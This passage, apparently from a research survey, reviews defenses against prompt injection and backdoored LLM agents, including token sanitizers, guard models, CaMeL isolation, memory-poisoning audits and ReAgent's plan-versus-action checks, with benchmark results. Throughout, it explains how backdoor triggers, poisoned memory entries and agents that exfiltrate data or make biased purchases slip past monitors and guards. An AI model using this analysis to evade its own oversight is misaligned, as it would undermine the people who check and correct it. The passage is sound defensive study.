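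The guardrail model has to be fairly capable. GPT-3.5 missed 15.74% of contaminated outputs and flagged 11.24% of clean ones, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 62.57% of clean outputs. These false-positive rates are per tool output. At a rate of 0.56%, about 11% of clean runs with 20 tool outputs would lose some text, assuming errors are independent, but the agent can often finish without the deleted words.

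*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier to label each token as part of an instruction to an AI system or not, then deletes the labeled tokens. The training examples distinguish instructions to machines from instructions to people. For example, if an email asks John to post his application form and also tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements, the method deletes only the instruction to the assistant. The classifier cannot follow instructions itself, so it is harder for an injection to take over.

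The table shows AgentDojo results for the version of CommandSans whose training data included some injections.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CommandSans | Tasks completed with no attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.67% | 3.48% | 69.07%, 77.32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.95% | 0.74% | 88.66%, 84.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 0.84% | 79.38%, 74.23% |

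Claude completed four fewer of the 97 tasks, and Gemini five fewer. A detector that halted the agent whenever it found an injection stopped every attack on GPT-4o, but the agent then completed only 7.22% of its ordinary tasks.

Both sets of results come from the defenses' developers, who also tried to defeat their own defenses. Shi and colleagues ran an automated search for injections that could get past PromptArmor, and the best ones succeeded 0.34% of the time. Das and colleagues invited expert attackers to beat CommandSans, and one of the attackers' 360 submissions succeeded by presenting its instruction as a third party's compliance rule. These results are encouraging, but benchmarks cannot rule out a better attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to the defense got past twelve recent defenses against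 jailbreaks and injections.

### Triggers that contain no instruction

A backdoor trigger gives these screeners much less to find. CommandSans should leave the word "Adidas" in a search result alone because it is not an instruction, and a version that deleted brand names would be useless for shopping. PromptArmor's guardrail model can also look for text that does not fit the user's task. That might catch an off-topic trigger, but an Adidas listing fits a search for sneakers.

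Neither paper tests this. Das and colleagues exclude attacks on the model's training from their threat model, and planting a rule in the weights is such an attack. *PARSE* (2026), which describes another method for sanitizing documents, raises a similar doubt, noting that nobody seems to have tested whether CommandSans's kind of labeling works on injections that read like ordinary professional prose.

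Das and colleagues also tested the instruction remover CommandSans on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables, code and news. On the questions about code, CommandSans deleted the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them, and attack success with GPT-4o fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%. We can infer that a trigger made of ordinary data would also survive.

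Screeners should do better when the trigger is itself an injection string, as in one of the attacks by Boisvert and colleagues, but they may not remove the whole string. On Agent Security Bench, CommandSans deleted 95–98% of the injected tokens. The remaining words would probably not work as an instruction, but they might still activate a backdoor trained on the whole string.

Using the same model for the agent and the screener creates a further risk. Shi and colleagues note that PromptArmor can use the agent's own model as its guardrail, which is reasonable against injections. But if that model has a backdoor, screening exposes it to the trigger. A guardrail model from another developer would avoid this, unless it had also been poisoned.

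### Run-time guards in *Malice in Agentland*

Boisvert and colleagues ran the most relevant test of screening on agents that do have backdoors, using two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, a customer service agent looks up customers' records and changes their orders. The main test set has 115 retail tasks. In WebArena, the agent operates websites, and the test used a subset of 165 tasks. When triggered, the agent sent private information to the attacker's server: the customer's details on τ-Bench and the user's goal on WebArena.

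The experiments used two kinds of trigger, and both appeared in observations. The first kind looked harmless. On WebArena it was a passage of general prose about web accessibility, placed in the hidden page element mentioned earlier. The agent reads a text outline of each page, and the outline included this element. On τ-Bench it was a privacy notice in the customer data. The second kind was an injection string containing an explicit instruction to send the information. The smaller agent had learned from its teacher to obey this string.

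The researchers then added one of two guards. LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of filters, which they used to detect prompt attacks, insecure code and hidden characters. Granite Guardian is a guard model, which they set to detect jailbreaks, harm and unethical behavior. Each guard checked the agent's observation and the action that followed, and ended the task if it flagged either. It could therefore stop an attack at the trigger or at the upload.

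| Benchmark and trigger | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, privacy notice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| τ-Bench, injection string | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebArena, accessibility text | 100% | 93.94% | 95.15% |
| WebArena, injection string | 91.65% | 84.55% | 92.73% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The two WebArena rows, for example, come from different models, and poisoned examples made up 25% of the training data in one and 2.3% in the other. Comparisons within a row are fairer and show almost no protection. The apparent rise with Granite Guardian in the last row is within the margin of error.

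Harmless triggers only partly explain why the guards stopped so few attacks. LlamaFirewall lowered attack success on WebArena by about 6 points when the trigger was a harmless passage and by about 7 when it was an injection that openly addressed AI agents. The guards let through both the injection text, which an injection detector ought to recognize, and the upload. PromptArmor or CommandSans might have removed the injection string, but no one has reported trying them on these agents.

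LlamaFirewall seemed to help in one set of extra tests, where Boisvert and colleagues tested agents on airline tasks after they had learned the backdoor on retail tasks. Attack success fell from 54.63% without the guard to 36.79% with it for the 3-billion-parameter model, but went from 98.11% to 99.13% for the 7-billion-parameter version. If the guard had detected the trigger, it should have stopped both agents, so the smaller model's drop may reflect chance or the way that model wrote its actions.

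On the retail tasks, LlamaFirewall's false-positive rate with the 7-billion-parameter model was between 0.29% and 1.74%. But it also missed every attack in the main retail test, and a detector that flags almost nothing will have few false positives.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute these guards' failures to judging inputs and outputs separately. An agent may have good reasons to send customer data to an outside service, so whether an upload is malicious depends on what the user asked for and what happened earlier in the run.

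### Guard models on training traces

Developers can also use guard models to remove poisoned examples before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned traces the guard model caught, followed by the share of clean traces it flagged.

| Guard model | WebArena, harmless trigger | WebArena, injection string | τ-Bench, harmless trigger | τ-Bench, injection string |
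|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 3.19%, 0.62% | 69.3%, 0.0% | 4.3%, 6.3% | 9.7%, 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46%, 9.32% | 6.6%, 6.0% | 7.8%, 51.8% | 20.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99%, 0.80% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.11%, 0.06% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.9% | 0.0%, 0.9% |

AprielGuard's jump on the web data is the clearest sign that an explicit instruction makes a poisoned trace easier to find. However, the two sets of traces also differ in how they were made. For the harmless-looking set, the researchers copied examples from an existing dataset, inserted the hidden element and replaced the agent's action with an upload. For the other set, they had a teacher agent explore websites that contained the injection. Judge models then labeled the resulting traces and discarded poor ones in two further steps. Only traces in which the teacher obeyed the injection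 could pass the attack on to an agent trained on them.

The wording of the trigger is still the most likely cause. The injected page element contained the instruction followed by the opening of the same accessibility passage used as the harmless trigger, so the instruction was the main addition to the page. A researcher could measure the effect of the wording properly by taking one set of traces and changing only the hidden element's text.

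The same caution applies to Boisvert and colleagues' suggestion that the injection string "effectively jailbreaks" the weaker guards, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. Both caught even fewer poisoned traces when the string was present, but Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate on the web data also fell, from 0.80% to zero. The string can't explain that second drop, because clean traces don't contain it. The new traces may have contained less content that Qwen3Guard flags as harmful.

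On τ-Bench, AprielGuard flagged a larger share of clean traces than of poisoned traces with the harmless trigger. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of all clean traces because it classifies addresses and card numbers as violations, and retail customers routinely provide them. Its rates for poisoned and clean traces are not fully comparable, since a poisoned trace counted as detected only if the guard flagged the correct turn. It often flagged a customer's card number but not the tool output containing the injection.

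Even at its best catch rate, 69.3%, AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces in the web data. Boisvert and colleagues point out that this is more than the 225 traces at which the web backdoor first began to work. They found that threshold with the harmless trigger, so it may be different for the injection string. Filtering might still have weakened the attack, and training on the remaining traces would show by how much.

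The same paper reports that further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors, and that a detector based on the model's weights flagged nearly every clean task.

### Keeping tool outputs away from the planner

Isolation does not depend on recognizing anything in the text. Simon Willison proposed the basic design, known as the dual-LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

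1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a complete Python program for the task before any tool has run.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each tool's output in a variable, and the planning model does not see what is in it.
3. When the program needs someone to read the text, for example to summarize meeting notes, it passes the variable to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
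4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply a security policy, such as a rule against emailing private data to people who have no right to see it.

Suppose a web page tells the agent to email the user's address to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the page, but the planning model never does. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it cannot send an email, and the injection cannot add an email step to a program that lacks one.

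Tool outputs can still influence which steps run. A program may include the rule "if the hotel is full, try the next one", and a false answer from a website would then make the agent try the next hotel. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose only among paths already in the program.

One benchmark for CaMeL adapts AgentDojo to systems where a lead agent delegates work to specialized agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in every agent. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. These tests used no security policies, so the reduction came from separating the planner from the data.

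All of the surviving attacks crossed from one agent to another. The lead agent copied website text containing the injection into its instructions to the next agent, whose planning model treated all of it as a trusted request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues then added a second channel between agents, which carries tool outputs as variables that the next planner cannot read, and no attack succeeded after that.

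A backdoor trigger could pass between agents the same way. The word "Adidas" might start in a search result, where the first agent's planner cannot see it, and end up in the request that the second agent's planner reads. This would turn an observation trigger into a request trigger. The second channel should block this too, but it has only been tested against injections.

Isolation reduces task completion more than screening does. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. One reason is that the planner has to write code to process tool outputs it has never seen.

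*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner sometimes has to read untrusted content to know its next step, which breaks its isolation from that content. For example, an agent operating an unfamiliar website often has to read the page to decide where to click. Isolation is therefore hardest to apply to agents like those in the WebArena tests, which encounter a lot of untrusted text.

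Information from the data may also reach the planner indirectly. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identifies a leak in CaMeL's implementation, where the data-tracking system runs inside an ordinary retry loop that it does not track. Such a leak may be too narrow to carry a trigger, but a developer would need to check what information reaches the planner when a program fails and restarts.

### Which triggers the planner still reads

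The CaMeL tests ran prompt injections against models without backdoors, so CaMeL's effect on backdoors has to be inferred from its design. If the planning model has a backdoor, that effect would depend on which triggers the model reads.

| Trigger location | Would the planning model read the trigger? |
|---|---|
| User's request | Yes |
| Deployment context | Yes, if the planner receives the system prompt |
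| Observation | No, provided that the isolation holds |
| Memory | Only if the system gives stored entries to the planner |
| The agent's own plan | Yes, because the planner writes it |
| Several steps together | Only the cues in the request, the context or the plan |

Isolation does not protect against a trigger in the request. If "sneakers" activates the backdoor, the planner can write a program that searches only for Adidas. The interpreter will run it because the design defines a correct run as one that follows the planner's program. Dongol explicitly makes the same assumption, trusting the planner and leaving the correctness of its plan out of scope. A security policy might still stop a program that uploads the user's credentials, but buying shoes would not violate such a policy.

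The design looks stronger against attacks that need several cues. With *Chain-of-Trigger*, a CaMeL planner would read the cue in the request but finish writing its program before the later cues appeared, so the planner's backdoor should not activate.

Isolation should also stop the τ-Bench attack by Boisvert and colleagues, which places the trigger in the customer data. The planner would write its program without reading that data, so the program would contain no upload. The main advantage over screening is that this works for the harmless-looking privacy notice as well as the injection string, because the planner reads neither.

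Dongol's work gives this argument some mathematical support. It analyzes agents in which a trusted planner fixes the steps, a model carries out the ones that need reading or writing, and a monitor approves each tool call. The model may deviate from the plan when it reads untrusted text. Dongol represents this with a function:

$$\mathit{parse} : \mathit{Val} \to \big(\mathit{Tool} \times (\mathit{Mem} \to \mathit{Val}^*)\big)_\perp$$

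The function takes a piece of untrusted text from the set $\mathit{Val}$. It returns either a tool and a rule for computing the call's arguments from the agent's memory $\mathit{Mem}$, or $\perp$, meaning the model ignores the text. The attacker may choose any such function.

The monitor uses a "fence", which permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up an account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The email tells the agent to send the account number to a website. The fence has already withdrawn the web tool by the time the model reads this, so the call fails. Dongol proves that the fence prevents such calls from revealing any difference in the user's data that the plan alone would have kept hidden. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that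 when the model disobeys is fixed in advance.

Dongol writes about injections, but the function does not require the text to look like an instruction. It could map the word "Adidas" to a call that uploads the user's address. The proof therefore appears to cover a backdoored model with an innocent-looking trigger in an observation, as long as the planner is sound and the other assumptions hold. However, an agent isolated in this way could not read an email and then reply to it. The proof also concerns only leaks, so it does not cover an agent that buys the wrong shoes without revealing anything.

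### When the model that reads the text has the backdoor

An observation trigger that never reaches the planner still reaches the quarantined model, which reads tool outputs. If that model has the backdoor, the trigger can activate it. The model cannot call a tool, but it can return a false value.

As far as we can tell from its design, CaMeL would leave the success rate of the attack on the shopping agent unchanged. A clean planner might write a program that searches for white sneakers, asks the quarantined model which result best fits the request, and buys that one. If Adidas products appear in the results, they activate the backdoor in the quarantined model, which names an Adidas pair, and the program buys it. Every step is in the plan, and a policy that limits the price or the choice of shops would allow the purchase.

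Dongol's version of the dual-LLM pattern allows for this kind of damage. An injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the attacker may choose how that answer depends on everything the model receives, including secrets. A backdoored quarantined model fits that description. If the program later puts the answer in an outgoing email, private data could leave with it. CaMeL's tracking should help here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels data by its origin and applies its policies to each tool call, so it can block private data even in an email that looks normal. This tracking would not catch a biased recommendation, because the recommendation contains no private data.

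Developers could restrict what the quarantined model can return. If the program needs a delivery date, the interpreter can reject anything that is not a date, which leaves less room for abuse. This does not help when the harmful answer is a valid one, like the name of a product on the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* proposes adding redundancy inside the quarantined part of the system. Asking models from two developers the same question might expose a backdoor that only one model has. But the models would also disagree about which sneakers are best for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and each disagreement could cause a false alarm.

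Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for planning and reading in each of their tests. If that model were backdoored, it would be exposed to triggers in the request when planning and to triggers in observations when reading. Yang and colleagues' two shopping backdoors could test this directly. If the reasoning above is right, the backdoor triggered by "sneakers" in the request should work when the poisoned model does the planning, and the one triggered by Adidas products in the results should work only when it does the reading.

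## Auditing the agent's memory

Screening a tool output protects the agent when it reads the text, but many agents save part of what they read and do, and reuse it in later sessions. A planted sentence can then come back weeks later as one of the agent's own notes. Memory audits try to find such entries. In all the tests below, the attacker planted malicious entries and the model had no backdoor, so we can only infer how these audits would work on a backdoored model.

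### How a stored entry reaches the model

An agent first writes an entry, such as a customer's preference or a record of how it completed a task. In many systems, a language model summarizes or rewrites the text before saving it. The entry then sits in the store. When a new request $q_t$ arrives, a retrieval function $\mathcal{R}$ picks the $K$ entries in the store $\mathcal{M}_t$ that seem most relevant to it:

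$$\mathcal{M}_r = \mathcal{R}(q_t, \mathcal{M}_t, K)$$

Finally, the agent's software inserts the retrieved entries $\mathcal{M}_r$ into the model's input next to the request, and the model plans its actions from both.

A check can run at several points along this path, with different information available at each. When an entry is written, the check can use the entry, its source and whatever the store already contains, but not the requests that will later retrieve the entry. A check on the whole store can compare entries with each other. At retrieval, a check can examine the request and the selected entries together. After an incident, an auditor also knows which action caused harm and can work backward from it.

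Checks that run when an entry is written to memory have to cover several channels, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four. In *MemPoison*'s tests, malicious entries did more damage when they arrived through tool outputs or other agents than through a user's messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a malicious entry looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

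### Poisoned entries and backdoored models

Memory can play two roles in a backdoor attack. In one, the memory store contains the malicious content and the model is clean. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with agents for driving, question answering and health records. A trigger in the user's request steers retrieval toward the poisoned entries, which are rarely retrieved without it. The paper reports an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each agent, with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned and a loss of at most 1% in ordinary performance.

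The attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the retrieval system. In Agent Security Bench, where the attacker can't see inside that system, Zhang and colleagues measured an average success rate of only 7.92% across 13 models. The highest rate was 25.65%, for Llama 3.1 8B.

Memory can also supply just the trigger, while the malicious rule is in the model's weights. Suppose a backdoored shopping agent favors Adidas whenever a saved note mentions running. The note is true, the customer wants the agent to remember it, and a clean model would use it properly.

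Nobody has reported testing these audits on a model with such a rule. The attackers in the A-MemGuard and MemMorph papers cannot change the model, *MemPoison* explicitly excludes tampering with weights, and the MemAudit tests used standard commercial and open models.

### Why an entry can look harmless

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of an office agent whose memory contains the note "always prioritize urgent-looking emails". A reviewer would probably accept this as a sensible working habit. But if the user later asks the agent to deal with the most important message in the inbox, and the inbox contains a phishing email marked urgent, the note directs the agent to that email. Neither the note nor the request is malicious, so a check that reads only the note is unlikely to reject it.

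*MemPoison* sorts malicious entries into three kinds, based on when the harm becomes visible:

- A direct entry is harmful by itself, such as a false statement that a company's software has moved to an address the attacker controls.
- A compositional attack spreads the false claim over several entries. One might mention a second server, another might praise its speed, and a third might give its address. Each is plausible, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together.
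- A dormant entry takes effect only during a certain kind of task, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on every month-end financial report.

### Filters that read one entry at a time

Agent Security Bench includes two detectors for poisoned memory. One measures perplexity, and the other uses a language model to check whether an entry looks compromised. Wei and colleagues cite the benchmark as showing that even advanced detectors based on language models miss 66% of poisoned entries. That figure is hard to interpret without the matching false-positive rate, since a strict threshold alone can make a detector miss most attacks.

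Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemMorph*, set the false-positive rate first and then measured how much protection was left. Their attack uses entries that read like ordinary facts, incident reports and company policies to steer an agent toward a risky tool. It needs no special trigger, since any request about the targeted kind of task can bring the entries up. The store held 300 legitimate entries and three poisoned ones. Three filters each read every entry before storage and rejected the ones they flagged:

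1. The perplexity filter used GPT-2 and rejected entries above the 95th percentile for legitimate ones.
2. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. Its training data contained no examples of the attacks in the test.
3. The auditor was GPT-4o mini, with a prompt asking whether an entry was genuine or meant to influence the agent's choice of tools.

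| Filter | Legitimate entries rejected | Attack success | Tasks in which a poisoned entry was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 4.7% | 65.8% | 82.1% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 3.9% | 69.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o mini auditor | 4.3% | 54.9% | 72.3% |

The auditor did best, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded against it, even though its prompt described the attacker's goal, which a defender might not know. The perplexity filter worked much better against an attack that adds machine-optimized strings to entries. With the filter in place, that attack succeeded only 12.4% of the time.

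The reported false-positive rates may be too low, because the researchers measured them on the same 300 legitimate entries they used to calibrate the filters. Even at these rates, manual review would be tedious. At 4.3%, the auditor rejects about 13 of the 300 legitimate entries, so even if it caught all three poisoned entries, fewer than one in five rejected entries would be malicious. At the poisoning rate in *AgentPoison*, a reviewer would see more than 40 rejected legitimate entries for every poisoned one.

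*MemPoison* compares 12 defenses on 1,227 test cases and averages the results over ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counts as successful if the agent's response matches what the attacker wanted. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent answered correctly when there was no attack.

| Defense | Direct | Compositional | Dormant | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
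| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 61.28% |
| Perplexity filter, adapted to the test | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% | 93.15% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Combined defense | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The combined defense uses a consistency check, a filter for unusual entries and a retrieval method that favors reliable sources. It gave the best protection with almost no loss of accuracy. However, accuracy measures false positives only indirectly, since an agent can lose a useful entry and still answer the test question.

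*MemPoison* concludes that checks made when entries are written to memory fail mainly on compositional and dormant entries. The attack success rates that remain with the defense in place support this, but dormant attacks also succeeded far more often to begin with. Relative to no defense, the judge cut the success rate of direct attacks by 73%, dormant attacks by 75% and compositional attacks by 57%, so it handled dormant entries about as well as direct ones. One likely reason is that a dormant entry states both the condition and the malicious action, which a careful reader can notice, whereas no single entry in a compositional attack contains the whole instruction. Consistent with this, in the benchmark's analysis of individual cases, the fragments caused the harmful response 83.6% of the time once the agent retrieved them all together.

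### Trust scores

A trust score rates how much the agent should rely on a memory entry, based on information beyond the entry's text, such as where it came from, whether it has led to good results and whether other entries contradict it. At retrieval, an entry with a low score ranks below a slightly less relevant one with a high score.

*MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, describes a detailed version. A verifier judges each completed run, and the system saves the verdict with the resulting memory entry, along with a confidence level, usage statistics and links to conflicting entries. The system uses these labels to decide which entries to retrieve, merge or archive. On WebArena, this raised the success rate by 5.3–7.9 points over the best earlier memory system in the comparison. The tests measured task performance, not resistance to poisoning, so they show that such labels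 can be useful but not that they are secure.

*MemPoison* tests a source-reliability defense, which changes the ranking of entries at retrieval according to how reliable their sources seem. It cut the success rate of compositional attacks from 51.73% to 17.04%, the largest reduction of any single defense. But it barely affected direct attacks, which still succeeded 43.70% of the time, or dormant attacks, which succeeded 71.79% of the time. A compositional attack needs the agent to retrieve several entries together, so lowering the rank of one can be enough to break it. A single malicious entry can probably still work at a lower rank if it stays among the $K$ entries that the agent retrieves.

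The benchmark also tested two defenses by Sunil and colleagues, whose work on memory poisoning combines trust scoring with sanitization. Overall attack success fell from 62.55% to 27.27% with their memory sanitization and to 30.82% with their input moderation. Both defenses worked better against direct entries than against the other two kinds.

Information about an entry's source may also reveal coordinated attacks. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield* (2026), argue that such attacks leave traces in metadata that a check on content alone would miss. For instance, several entries supporting the same unusual advice might come from one new account within an hour. Reading such fields needs no language model, so it should take little compute. Deshmukh and Das also note that earlier defenses offer no guarantee on false positives that holds when the operator switches models.

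### A-MemGuard's consensus check

A-MemGuard works at retrieval and compares what each entry leads the agent to do. It relies on most of the retrieved entries being harmless.

1. The agent retrieves $K$ entries for the request.
2. For each entry $m_i$, the agent's own model explains how that entry bears on the request. The system turns the explanation into a short chain of things and relations, called a reasoning path, $\rho_i$.
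3. A scoring function measures how far each path departs from the others: $s_i = \mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}(\rho_i, \{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K\})$.
4. The system drops any entry whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the agent plans with the rest.
5. The rejected path goes into a second store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

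In the email example, four retrieved notes might lead the agent to check the sender and the deadline, while the fifth leads it straight to the urgent message. The fifth path stands out even though the note itself looked reasonable. The lesson store is meant to keep one error from causing more. If the agent acts on a bad note and saves the result as a success, it has a second bad example to follow next time.

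Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, and by more than 97% for an agent that works with health records. When the attacker couldn't access the memory store directly and had to get entries saved through ordinary conversation, the reduction was more than 60%, so a sizable share of those attacks may still have succeeded. A-MemGuard also had the highest accuracy on ordinary tasks of the defenses compared.

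This accuracy doesn't measure how many good entries the check throws away. A legitimate exception could look just like an attack. If four notes describe how to email invoices and a fifth records that one client wants them by post, the fifth leads to a different path. Dropping it would be a false positive, and the agent would then save the correct procedure as a mistake to avoid.

The check also needs at least two entries to compare. *MemForm* (2026) tests an adapted version that skips validation when there is only one entry, because consensus is undefined for a single entry. More generally, *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) notes that the check fails when poisoned entries form the consensus.

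The overhead grows with $K$ because the model must write an explanation for every retrieved entry before starting the task. The survey mentioned earlier puts this overhead at about 15% of throughput, but it also describes A-MemGuard as a check that runs before entries are saved. That doesn't match the published design, so the figure needs confirmation.

### MemAudit's replays after an incident

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful action that someone has already noticed, and ask which entries caused it. Their method gives each entry two scores. To get the first, the auditor removes one entry, runs the same request again and checks whether the harm disappears:

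$$\text{CMIS}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h(q^*, y_{-i})$$

Here $q^*$ is the request, $y^*$ is the harmful output, and $y_{-i}$ is the output of the rerun without entry $m_i$. The function $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. An entry scores 1 if the agent behaves normally without it and 0 if nothing changes. The auditor adds up these scores over all recorded incidents.

The second score measures how strongly an entry contradicts others on the same subject. To compute it, the auditor links entries with similar meanings and uses a small language model to detect contradictions between them. The auditor then puts both scores on a common scale and combines them, giving the replay score a weight of 0.6 and the contradiction score a weight of 0.4. It deletes the top-ranked entries all at once, so that an early deletion can't distort later replays.

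Tan and colleagues tested this on an attack called MINJA, which gets malicious entries into memory through normal conversation. In the question-answering task, questions containing the word "food" led the agent to give wrong answers. In the shopping task, a request for a toothbrush led it to buy a DenTek product. Both triggers are in the request, and the model itself is clean. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory store in the question-answering task and 15% in the shopping task.

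| Task and model | Before audit | Replays only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

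Deleting the same number of entries at random, or by simpler rules, left attack success between 49% and 87.3%, so the ranking found entries that mattered to the attack. In a separate test at the same level of poisoning, DeepSeek's rate on the questions was 0% instead of 10%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The results are sensitive to the weight. With a weight of 0.4 on the replays, 24–36% of attacks still succeeded, and with 0.8, 19–40% did. An operator would have no labeled attacks to tune the weight on, and 0.6 might not be the best choice for another agent.

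MemAudit also stopped working when more of the store was poisoned. With 25% of entries poisoned, attacks on the questions succeeded 40–70% of the time after the audit. On the shopping task, with 24% poisoned, the rate was at least 80%. The replay formula helps explain this, because if two entries can each cause the harmful purchase, removing only one doesn't prevent it, so both score 0. Poisoned entries that support each other also produce fewer contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory in such cases.

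The harm function made the test easier than a real investigation would be. On the shopping task, it counted a run as harmful if the request was for a toothbrush and the agent bought the DenTek product. The function therefore contains the attacker's goal, which Tan and colleagues say the auditor doesn't know. A real store owner would see an ordinary purchase and might never start an audit.

The paper reports how often attacks succeeded after the deletions, but not how many legitimate entries were deleted. The low attack success rates on the questions show that the agent could again answer the attacked questions correctly, so the audit must have left enough useful memory for those. Each incident requires one replay per retrieved entry. A question needs about five replays, and each replay of a purchase can take up to 15 steps. Apart from these model calls, the audit can run on an ordinary workstation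 with one graphics card.

### What the audits might find if the model has the backdoor

The shopping agent described earlier favors Adidas when a saved note mentions running. A filter that checks notes as they are saved would have even less evidence here than with *MemPoison*'s dormant entries, which state the action the attacker wants. "The customer runs on weekends" contains no action. A trust score wouldn't help much either, because the information came from the customer. It might help if the attacker had to plant the note through an untrusted web page.

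A-MemGuard could do better, because it examines the effect of each entry separately. Only the path for the running note would contain the trigger. If the backdoor changes the model's explanation, that path should diverge from the others, and the system would drop the note before the agent acts. The check would miss a backdoor that changes the final purchase but not the explanation. It would also fail if the trigger were a word in the request, such as "sneakers", because every path includes the request. All $K$ explanations could then agree on Adidas, the attacker's choice.

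MemAudit should also be able to find the note if someone reports the purchase. When the auditor removes the note and repeats the request, the agent shops normally, so the note gets a high replay score. Its contradiction score would be low because nothing else in the agent's memory contradicts the claim that the customer runs.

The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the note was poisoned. Deleting it would remove a true fact but leave the backdoor, which would fire again once the customer mentions running and the agent saves it. Replaying the request with the same memory on another developer's model could help tell the two cases apart. A poisoned entry that tells the agent what to buy would probably influence both models, whereas an innocent note should affect only the one with the backdoor. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because clean models also differ in how readily they follow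 a malicious entry.

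## Comparing the agent's stated reasoning with its actions

MemAudit looks for the cause of a harmful action by rerunning the request without one of the memory entries. A defense can also compare an agent's plan with its actions in a single run, because many agents write down what they intend to do before they do it. If a user asks for a file search and the agent deletes files, the deletion conflicts with the request and may also conflict with the agent's stated plan. These conflicts could appear regardless of where the trigger was.

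Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a defense called ReAgent on this idea in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, which also supplied the earlier results on rewriting requests. The paper tests ReAgent only on triggers in the request, so its coverage of the other trigger locations is inferred from its design.

### ReAgent's two checks

ReAgent, short for "Reverse and Reflective Agent", makes two comparisons and uses the agent's own language model to judge both.

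At every step, the execution check compares the thought $T_i$ with the action $A_i$ that follows it. The result, $\kappa_{\text{exec}}(T_i, A_i)$, is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The planning check runs once, after the agent has finished. The model $\mathcal{M}$ reads the thoughts from the whole run, $T_{1:n}$, and guesses what the user asked for. If $p$ is the prompt for this job, the guessed instruction is

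$$I' = \mathcal{M}(T_{1:n} \mid p)$$

The model then compares $I'$ with the user's real instruction $I$. The result, $\kappa_{\text{plan}}(I, I')$, is 1 if they are consistent and 0 otherwise. A zero from either check raises an alarm.

The prompts contain worked examples and instructions for the model to explain its verdict and name any suspicious action. One example for a database agent flags a query that only counts rows, because the agent's thought mentioned deleting rows but not counting them. ReAgent therefore looks for unannounced or unrequested actions, including harmless ones.

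The method requires an agent that writes a thought before each action, but it can be used without access to the model's weights, retraining or a detection threshold.

### A file search that deletes files

Li, Liang and colleagues illustrate the checks with an agent that works on files through a Linux command line. The user asks how often the word "error" occurs in a file called system.txt. The ".txt" in the request is the trigger.

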